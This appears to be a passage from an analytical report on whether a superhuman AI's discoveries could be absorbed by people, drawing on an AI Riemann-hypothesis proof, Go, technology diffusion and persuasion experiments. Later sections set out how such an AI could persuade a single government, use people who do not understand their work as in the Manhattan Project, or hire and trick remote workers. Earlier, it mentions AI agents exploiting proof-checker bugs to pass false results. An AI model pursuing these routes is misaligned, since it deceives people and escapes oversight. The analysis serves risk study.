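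Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that, the day after the announcement, two independent groups of Lean experts jointly stated that they had "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The quoted part of their statement doesn't mention the generalised hypothesis. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99 percent certain.

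Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* pointed out that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the theorem in the file was really the Riemann hypothesis. This should be a small job, because Lean's shared library has for some years contained a statement of the hypothesis only a few lines long. A reader mainly has to confirm that the final theorem matches that statement and adds no assumptions.

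Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge chose the approach, but he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University accepted that the proof had passed the computer's check, but he says in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he does not understand it yet and still has to do the work. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

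Tao was speaking soon after the announcement, and mathematicians may come to understand the proof better. OpenAI's October release had included a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. By late November mathematicians had analysed that proof enough to recognise many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said it combined things that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage or mental capacity to put together. His first impression was that Alpöge's proof was quite different. If that is right, mathematicians will have fewer familiar ideas to start from.

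Human proofs are slow to absorb too. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that they were still working through it, although computers had checked Alpöge's proof in a day. As of December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. According to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's president said the rules dated from before AI.

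### DeMillo and Lipton's case against unread proofs

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof becomes knowledge through a social process. Mathematicians read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it, and the theorem becomes reliable by surviving this scrutiny and use. The three authors were challenging the hope that engineers could make software trustworthy by proving it correct. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's October release. AI has made proofs almost effortless to produce, but people have only as much attention as before. In their view, large numbers of unread proofs therefore add nothing to mathematics and use up the attention the field depends on.

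DeMillo and Lipton start with definitions. Their example is Euler's formula for solid shapes with flat faces, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. It holds for a cube, but a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Euler had not excluded such shapes, and mathematicians argued for about a hundred years before they worked out which shapes the formula was about. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to make the same kind of mistake when translating a problem into Lean, and to produce correct proofs of the wrong statement.

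The danger is real, but the example shows that it isn't unique to machines. Mathematicians had a human proof, by one of the best mathematicians in history, and it still took them a century. The risk also varies widely between results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be at much less risk than a theorem about a concept an AI had just invented, because mathematicians settled the definitions behind the hypothesis long ago.

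DeMillo and Lipton also ask who verifies the proof checker itself. They describe what Tao called a "summer of Lean soundness bugs" in 2026, when AI agents found ways to get false results past the system. Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and an independent checker called Nanoda missed the error too. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one false theorem in a shared library could let people prove any statement.

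Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual answer to the worry about kernel bugs, which is that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The Collatz episode shows that this protection can fail, much as agreement among copies of an AI can. But DeMillo and Lipton overstate the problem when they say a mathematician must also trust the language model and its translation into code, because the kernel checks the finished code wherever it came from. The mathematician still has to trust the statement, the kernel and the computer it runs on, but this is far less than a referee takes on trust in a 900-page paper. An AI trying to make people believe something false would be more worrying, because it could deliberately search for kernel bugs.

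Finally, they ask what use the proof would be even if the statement were right and the checker flawless. If nobody can read it, they say, it carries a single bit of information, verified or not verified. Mathematicians value a proof for the techniques they can use elsewhere, which is why Erdős and Atle Selberg were admired for a new proof of the prime number theorem half a century after others first proved it.

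DeMillo and Lipton propose that a company that thinks its AI has solved an important problem choose one result and send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts nearly every reasonable proposal for a short talk. The presenter would have to defend the definitions and answer questions from the floor. This is a good test of whether anybody understands a proof, but a presenter could fail it even if the theorem is true. Alpöge would have struggled with some of the questions in November, yet Maynard was almost certain that the proof was correct.

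Tao shares part of their worry. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's release, he argued that solving problems is only a means to wider ends. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a coast but are not their destination. Mathematicians often learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final solution. He fears that if a machine solves the problem first, people will stop exploring the other routes and may never find the ideas there. He called any further blind pursuit of problem-solving alone "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics".

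Stent's premature discoveries had little effect because nobody could build on them. Tao describes a result that has an immediate effect, because it discourages the work that would have made it understandable. He wants mathematicians to give more credit for digesting proofs, meaning simplifying them and connecting them to other work. DeMillo and Lipton go further and say that an unreadable proof does not function as a proof. That is partly a dispute about what the word "proof" should mean, but the evidence indicates that people can use a result even when they cannot read its proof.

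### Using what nobody understands

In October, Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's proofs was directly relevant to his research. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) summarises a Financial Times interview in which he said the proof simplified his work but did not give him a clear idea of why the result was true. He doubted whether anyone understood it "even to this day". Life.ru adds that the proof concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems, spared him a series of technical difficulties, and still needed checking.

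Kim could use the result because a theorem's conditions and conclusion are stated exactly. His argument needed the result to be true but did not depend on how it was proved. The Riemann hypothesis is a larger example. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers on what would follow if it were true, including a limit on the error in estimating the number of primes up to a given size, and all those consequences become theorems once the hypothesis is proved. The understanding step would take no time for these uses, because people have already worked them out.

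Doctors have long used drugs without understanding how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane explained how it relieves pain in 1971. If doctors had insisted on understanding it first, aspirin would have been a premature discovery for 72 years. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they cause unconsciousness. Doctors could use these drugs because they could see their effects, and later because clinical trials measured them.

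AlphaFold, a more recent example, estimates how reliable each part of a predicted structure is but does not explain why the protein folds as it does. Biologists use the predictions anyway and check the ones that matter most in the laboratory.

In all these cases people relied on a test instead of understanding. The test is a proof for a theorem, a trial for a drug, and a comparison with measurements for a protein structure. So people could use a superhuman AI's results without following them if they had a reliable way to test them. Testing would bring back the delays of the evidence step. A computer can check a proof in a day, but a trial of a drug that nobody understands takes as long as any other trial, and perhaps longer, since researchers who know how a drug works can guess which patients it might harm.

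The mathematician David Manderscheid disagrees, writing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* that you can't apply a piece of mathematics if you don't know why it works. His example is compressed sensing, which lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer scans. Its inventors had to understand several fields deeply and ask the right question. Kim's case shows that Manderscheid's general claim is too strong, but he is probably right about finding new uses. People who know only that a theorem is true can use it in arguments they already have. To see that it might help with medical scanners, they would probably need to know something about why it is true. A superhuman AI could look for such uses itself, and would then have to explain only what the new machine does.

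Using a result without understanding it is also risky at the limits of what people have tested. A drug may act differently in pregnancy, and AlphaFold may be less reliable for proteins unlike those it learned from. Theorems are safer because their conditions are explicit, but a physicist still has to judge whether a real material meets those conditions. The physics paper *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) predicts that machines will produce verified proofs that most physicists will find hard to absorb. It suggests that physicists test the results numerically and rederive manageable pieces of the argument by familiar methods.

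### What players learned from stronger machines

Chess and Go players have had longer than mathematicians to learn from machines that are better than any human. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than the best human players. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in the program that people did not have and teach them to grandmasters.

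Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to ideas about how to choose a move. They kept a pattern only if another neural network could learn it from examples and get better at choosing moves, and only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. For each remaining idea, they collected chess positions in which it decided the best move. Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions alone, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start.

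The result is encouraging, but the experiment was very small. Four grandmasters solved a limited number of positions, and there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved through practice alone. Grandmasters are also the people best placed to understand a chess program. Schut and colleagues had already discarded the ideas that a machine could not learn from examples, so the experiment did not test whether some of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond teaching. The results do suggest that an idea can be new to the best human experts and still be within their reach.

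There is far more evidence from Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to judge each move by how much it changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of professional play changed little for decades and then rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and the quality of these new moves improved.

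A separate study by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues compared 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals from before and after Go programs became publicly available. Players made fewer mistakes afterwards, and their worst mistakes were less serious. They improved most early in the game, and younger players gained more than older ones.

The gain early in the game suggests that some of the improvement comes from memorization, because the opening is the part players can most easily learn by heart from a program without knowing why its moves are good. But if players had only copied, they should have gained little from inventing moves of their own. Neither study can cleanly separate memorization from understanding, because a player who copies a good move often works out the reason for it later.

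Go is an unusually favourable case for learning from an AI. A player can try any move, as often as she likes, and see at once how much worse it is than the program's choice, whereas a biologist trying to learn from an AI's theory may wait months for the result of one experiment. Even so, professionals took years to absorb part of what the programs had shown them, and the programs are still much stronger.

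## Whether the AI could persuade people to adopt its results

Go professionals who ignored the programs risked losing to players who studied them. Most people who could use a new discovery face less pressure to adopt it, and many have reasons to wait. The spread of a technology through firms, professions and institutions, called diffusion, therefore often takes far longer than its invention.

### Why useful inventions spread slowly

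American factories took about four decades to get much out of electricity. *Парадоксът на 2026* (24 Chasa, 2026) summarises the economist Paul David's account, in which electricity raised factory productivity only in the 1920s. At first owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else where it was. The steam engine had driven all the machines through overhead shafts and belts, so the machines stood wherever the shafts reached. The large gains came when owners built new factories in which each machine had its own small motor, so they could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

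Reorganisation like this costs money before it brings any in, and so does training, because people work more slowly while they learn. In medicine and aviation, a regulator usually has to approve a product first. Liability makes people cautious even where the rules permit something new. If a patient comes to harm, a doctor who followed accepted practice can defend herself in court more easily than one who followed a machine's advice that nobody could explain. Some people also distrust whoever is offering the invention. When the United States ended its Covid-19 emergency in May 2023, about three in ten Americans had not completed a first course of vaccine, although it was free and easy to get.

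A superhuman AI could do much of the work that caused these delays. It could redesign the factory, write the training materials and prepare the application to the regulator in days. But the regulator would still have to make the decision, and people who distrusted the AI would probably distrust its training too.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that such delays would apply even to very capable AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to have large effects that take decades to arrive.

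They separate invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns the methods into products, and diffusion, in which the products spread. Each stage has its own pace, so fast progress in invention does not by itself speed up the others. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and a later stage in which people adapt to the technology. In his example, language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it. Software becomes extremely personal only at the last stage.

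Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They cite a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that have seen such a failure have good reason to be cautious about the next tool. In such fields, Narayanan and Kapoor think that use will lag decades behind what the technology can do, because there is a limit to how fast organisations and regulators can change.

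Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position since. In May 2025 they argued that no capability threshold would bring sudden effects, and in September they published a companion guide to the essay.

The sepsis example supports only half of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. The tool failed because it was bad, and a superhuman AI would presumably build one that worked, but hospitals would still need time to find out that it worked. *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't say how long that would take, because it doesn't accept the premise of a superhuman AI. It is about a world with advanced AI, and it treats the usual idea of "superintelligent" AI as incoherent.

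### How far firms had adopted AI by late 2026

The Census Bureau asks American firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two, and in early October 2026, 24.6 percent said they had, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the share was 3.7 percent in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025, but the Bureau was then asking only about the production of goods and services. In November 2025 it began to ask about any business function, and the share rose to 17.3 percent.

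The Bureau then had to change the question again because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. In the first survey with the new wording, yes answers fell to 24.2 percent. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share who did not know rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, though nobody has shown that the new name was the cause.

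Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that an average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use it. Use also varies widely by industry. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at about 40 percent in the information sector and 14 percent in retail.

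Most of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three business functions or fewer. The OECD surveyed nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. In most OECD and G20 countries, between 60 and 75 percent use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10 percent use it daily for work (Nairametrics, *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge*, 2026). The OECD expects productivity gains to take time while firms reorganise, which is David's explanation for the factories.

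Executives have noticed little change from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, whose firms are probably larger than the typical American business. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. According to 24 Chasa, an October revision covered nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. In that version, 78 percent of firms used AI, and executives thought it had added only 0.2 percent to yearly productivity growth.

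Software is the best place to see where the gains from AI go, because programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all the tools together, including agents that work unattended, developers made 180 percent more commits (small bundles of saved changes), but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

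Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that follows the writing of code, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate how easily more code can make up for a shortage of this work, and arrive at an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means hardly at all. A simplified version of their model has a single stage. If *A* is the amount of code, *H* the human effort that follows, and both matter equally, then

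output = (½ *A*⁻³ + ½ *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The estimate of 0.25 gives an exponent of 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. When *A* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26 percent. Beyond that, even unlimited code adds almost nothing unless *H* grows too.

Users were another limit. Since mid-2025, developers have released more new apps in most of the four big marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or people take time to find good ones.

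### What these figures can show about a superhuman AI

The figures show that people can have access to a cheap, useful tool for years and still get little out of it. They are weaker evidence about a superhuman AI, because today's tools cause part of the delay. Developers review AI-written code because it may be wrong. An AI that wrote and reviewed code better than any person would take over *H* as well as *A*, and the ceiling in the formula would disappear. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer expects AI to clear many of the bottlenecks, except where a process depends on technical or institutional knowledge.

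The surveys also measure how many people use AI, whereas the argument from prematurity is about how many would use an AI's discoveries. The two can differ. If an AI found a better battery, only a few manufacturers would have to agree to use it, and phone owners would get it in their next phone without having to learn anything or trust anyone new. By contrast, a new way of running hospitals would spread only if the staff of each hospital accepted it. Adoption should therefore be quickest for results that fit inside products people already buy, and the Census figures are little evidence of how quickly those would spread.

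The figures can't separate delay caused by poor tools from delay caused by people. The history of electric motors suggests that people alone can cause a long delay, since factory owners had working motors for decades before they rebuilt their factories around them. But an AI, unlike a motor, could try to persuade people to adopt its results.

### What happened when AI argued with people

The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran four experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an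 AI about a neutral topic. Participants did not know whether their partner was human.

The best human persuaders in every group except the ordinary participants could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy statements themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them.

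| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion against the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gap, estimated separately for each experiment, narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual debater did better than the AI's average.

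In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how far opinions moved, better than the number of accurate claims did. A superhuman AI could presumably write as much and as quickly as these models and also argue better, but we can't tell from these experiments how much the better arguments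 would add.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An AI that needed somebody's support for a year would have to keep talking to them, and nobody has tested yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

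Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The experiments do not refute this, since participants lost nothing by changing an opinion and the donors risked at most a pound. But most useful discoveries are in the adopter's interest, so an AI offering a cure has an easier task.

### Demonstration, payment and competition

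An AI could also show people that its discovery works. Aspirin and anaesthetics spread this way without an explanation of how they worked, and people have little to dispute when the effect is large and quick to see.

Even so, an organisation can refuse to look at the evidence. In 1899 five American warships fired at an old ship for 25 minutes in all and hit it twice. Soon afterwards Lieutenant William Sims learned a better method from a British officer, in which the gunner keeps moving the gun so that it stays on the target as the ship rolls. Sims sent Washington report after report with the results. Officials first ignored them, then tested the method with a gun on solid ground, where the roll of a ship could not help the gunner, and concluded that it was impossible. Sims wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who put him in charge of target practice in 1902. In 1905 one gunner hit a target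 fifteen times in a minute at the range used in 1899.

The AI could also pay for training, cover the months of output a firm loses while it reorganises, and take on the risk of lawsuits. In the 1980s lawsuits drove several American companies out of making childhood vaccines. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation scheme for injuries, now funded by a tax on each dose. An AI with enough money could offer early users a similar guarantee, although the vaccine scheme took an act of Congress.

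Competition might do more than either. If one firm uses a discovery to halve its costs, its rivals have to follow or lose their customers. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects many established companies to adapt to AI and others to go bankrupt, as Kodak and Blockbuster did because of earlier digital technology. This pressure depends on a visible advantage, and most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had not yet seen one. Competition can also hurt firms that move too fast. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, about a year after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

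### From one listener to an institution

A regulator, an army or a profession is harder to persuade than a person in a conversation, because its decisions depend on rules and on people who check one another. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on highly capable AI imagine it dissolving human institutions and leaving only progress.

How much harder an institution is to persuade than one person depends on how it decides. Among Hackenburg's participants who began by opposing a statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, against 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. If nine officials oppose a proposal and each independently has a 48 percent chance of changing sides, a majority will support it 45 percent of the time. With a human persuader who wins over 30 percent, a majority will support it only 10 percent of the time, so voting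 enlarges the AI's advantage. If five offices must each approve the proposal instead, the AI will get all five approvals only 2.5 percent of the time, though that is about ten times the human's 0.24 percent.

Real officials would also be harder to persuade than these participants, who were paid to take part and had little at stake. Officials would talk to each other between conversations with the AI, and some would have their own AI to check what they had heard. A regulator often decides months after hearing the arguments, and in the experiments most of the persuasive effect had gone by then. Even a regulator whom the AI has convinced still has to justify the decision with evidence that the law recognises.

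The AI would have advantages that no lobbyist has. It could talk to every member of a profession at once, as often as they allowed, and answer each person's objections. It might also find out which offices really had to agree and look for a way to need fewer of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reach is a separate limit on persuasion, because people and platforms can refuse the conversation.

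Lee argues that military organisations and weapons makers would not share what they know with a rogue AI, and that people will not help with a project unless they understand what it is and why they should. The first point seems right if the AI announced itself as an enemy, but it is much weaker if the AI belonged to the army's own government or if the army believed the AI was on its side.

### People who expect to be persuaded

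If an AI could make a false claim as convincing as a true one, people who knew this would have good reason not to listen to it, because being convinced would be no evidence that a claim was true. Hackenburg's results already suggest this problem. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that the AI had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A sensible regulator might therefore refuse to discuss a proposal with the AI and ask only for trial results. The AI's superhuman persuasiveness would then help it little, and the regulator would ignore its honest arguments along with the dishonest ones.

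People don't seem to be this careful yet. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. But those were ordinary messages, which readers had no particular reason to fear. A government that had just seen an AI persuade several officials to make disastrous decisions would be more careful. The AI would then have to rely on results that people could test for themselves, and wait for them to do so.

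The objection also assumes that the AI has to convince people in general, but it may need only one adopter with enough resources. Suppose that 200 governments and companies could each put a discovery to use, and that each has only a 2 percent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. Widespread caution would do little to prevent adoption, because the AI needs to persuade only the least cautious of them. Their decisions would not be independent, since they read the same warnings and may share allies. That lowers the figure, perhaps by a lot, but competition between them raises it.

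The American atomic bomb project began with an appeal to one person, President Franklin Roosevelt. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first provided $6,000 for materials. He committed to a serious effort only in October 1941, after British scientists had calculated that a bomb small enough for an aircraft was feasible. Einstein's fame, a strong argument and the fear of a German bomb did not bring quick action until somebody had done the calculations, which a superhuman AI could have included with the letter.

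The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. This counts against Lee's claim that people help only when they understand what they are doing and why. The workers needed wages and a general belief in the war, and only the people in charge needed to understand the purpose. An AI that had won over one government could use people's existing trust in that government.

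A weapon, a trading strategy or a way of breaking codes needs only one adopter, because its owner can use it without anyone else's consent. Stopping an epidemic with a vaccine, however, requires most of the population to take it. The adopter also has to control the resources needed to use the discovery. A small country might approve an AI's new drug within a week but have no factory that could make it.

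## Whether the AI could act without anyone understanding or agreeing

An AI that used its own discoveries would not need anyone else to adopt them. People have sometimes worked this way. Around 1600, a member of the Chamberlen family of London surgeons invented the obstetric forceps, which can deliver a baby stuck in the birth canal. The family kept the design secret for more than a century. By some accounts, they brought the instrument to births in a locked box and blindfolded the mothers. The forceps saved lives even though other doctors neither understood nor adopted them.

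Whether others accept an idea therefore matters to a discoverer who wants recognition, or customers for the idea. Mendel could change biology only by convincing biologists. The Chamberlens wanted successful deliveries and the fees for them, and could have both without explaining anything. A superhuman AI that wanted a particular effect in the world would be in the Chamberlens' position. It would still have to test its idea and make whatever the idea required, but it could do so without anyone else understanding or adopting the idea.

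Because the Chamberlens kept their forceps secret, the forceps helped only at births the family attended. Anyone who uses a discovery alone is limited to what they can do themselves. An AI would be less limited if it could put other people to work without explaining what the work was for.

### Following instructions without understanding them

Yudkowsky imagines sending the design of an air conditioner to the eleventh century, in enough detail for people to build it. They follow the instructions and are surprised when cold air comes out.

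An air conditioner moves a fluid round a closed loop of pipe. A compressor squeezes the fluid while it is a vapour, which makes it hot. The hot vapour passes through coils outside the house, where it loses heat to the air and becomes liquid. The liquid goes through a narrow opening into coils indoors, where the pressure is low, so it evaporates and takes heat from the room. Builders who did not know how pressure affects temperature would see only a pump pushing something round a pipe.

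A page on the discussion forum LessWrong gives a tenth-century example. People of that time could think of some ways to cool a house, such as diverting a stream through the living room. But if one of them happened to imagine the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to expect it to cool anything.

People can follow instructions without understanding them, and they can examine a design in full without learning what it does. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky concludes from this that people could not tell from inspecting a very capable AI's output whether its consequences would be good. He also thinks that if people could fully understand an AI's plans in some field in advance, that AI would be much weaker than they are in that field.

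The second claim is too strong as a general rule. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the record networks in the degree–diameter problem, which a program verifies by counting. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible for plans whose success depends on physical facts the inspector does not know. For example, a tenth-century inspector who did not know how pressure relates to temperature could not have judged a plan that relied on that relation, however carefully he checked it.

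The eleventh-century builders would also have lacked gas-tight metal tubing, a fluid that boils at the right temperature, a motor and a supply of electricity. The sender would have had to include instructions for producing each of these, which would amount to a plan for several industries.

Even people who understood the physics could not easily produce a practical air-cooling machine. McGill University recounts that Michael Faraday cooled the air in his laboratory in 1820 by letting liquefied ammonia evaporate. The American doctor John Gorrie later designed an engine that made ice by compressing air, and used it to cool the air for his hospital patients. He had a patent by 1851, but the design was too costly and inefficient for anyone to manufacture widely.

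Following instructions also takes skill. "Solder this joint" is enough only for someone who can solder. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again, because so much of what the workers knew was never written down. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, replies that companies will train AI systems on this kind of knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her first point applies to existing chip factories. If the AI had designed an entirely new machine, nobody would have the unwritten knowledge yet, so the AI would have to rely on trial and error.

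But a sensible AI would look for something that eleventh-century builders could make, rather than send them an air conditioner. Bostrom made a similar point in 2023, according to Understanding AI, when Lee asked him about the trial and error that nanotechnology would need. He said a more intelligent designer would see many possible designs and could pick one that works even if some measurements are slightly off, as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them. Being able to choose among designs would also help with materials. Persian builders already cooled houses with wind towers and evaporating water, and someone who knew modern physics could presumably have improved on these methods, though not enough to match air conditioning.

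A superhuman AI would also have many discoveries to choose from, whereas Mendel had one. Suppose it had made a thousand and could put only one in a hundred to use with materials already on sale. Then 990 would stall, but it would still have ten to work with.

### How the Manhattan Project absorbed fission in secret

Hundreds of thousands of people helped to build the atomic bomb without knowing what they were building. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The American effort was small for more than half of that time. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to trace its later growth. The project existed mostly on paper in late 1942 and had 125,310 employees 22 months later. Accounts that the historian Stan Norris posted under the article show that monthly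 spending rose from $67,000 in October 1942 to $111 million in August 1944.

Only the people in charge needed to know what the work was for. According to the Nuclear Museum, Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be doing, and the interviewer told him only that it was secret.

The workers did not have to stay long either. On average, a fifth of the construction workforce at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, left every month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, nearly four people for every job at its peak. Most Americans were still astonished to learn of the project after Hiroshima, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*, which compares the project's payroll and plant to those of the car industry.

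Science was a small part of the Manhattan Project's cost. Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion that the project had spent by the end of 1945, about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. About 80 percent went to plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs and employed a couple of thousand people at most. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

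Wellerstein thinks German physicists were not very far behind in their understanding of the bomb, despite some mistakes, but Germany never came close to starting industrial production. So understanding was not enough to build a bomb, and the United States, which did build one, needed only a small number of people who understood the physics.

The table lists what the project used and whether an AI with enough money could have bought or hired the same in the ordinary way. The land figure comes from the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*. The figures for labour, buildings and electricity come from Wellerstein, who rejects the common claim that Oak Ridge used a seventh of the country's electricity.

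| What the project used | Amount | Could money alone have bought it? |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 125,310 at the peak | Yes, since many came for the wages |
| Buildings and equipment | $1.38 billion | Mostly, since private companies built and ran the plants under contract |
| Land at Oak Ridge | About 60,000 acres | Partly, but the Army could force owners to sell |
| Electricity | About 0.9 percent of US generation | Partly, but a federal agency supplied Oak Ridge |
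| Silver for the magnets that separated uranium | More than 13,000 tonnes | No, the Treasury lent it because the war had made copper scarce |

The project also had government protection from scrutiny, which nobody can buy. In 1943 a Senate committee investigating waste in war spending began to ask about Hanford. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, telephoned its chairman, Harry Truman, and asked him to stop, and he did. Truman learned what Hanford was for only after he became president in April 1945. A private company with a secret plant of that size could not have ended the inquiry that way.

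So the Manhattan Project is good evidence of what an AI could do with a government behind it, and weaker evidence of what it could do alone. Physicists in many countries understood fission within weeks of its discovery, so the project is also not an example of people using a result that nobody could follow. Most of the workers, however, did their jobs without understanding the work, much like Yudkowsky's eleventh-century builders.

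### Hiring by an AI

An AI does not need a body to employ people. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker can do, and can pay people, trick them or ask them for help.

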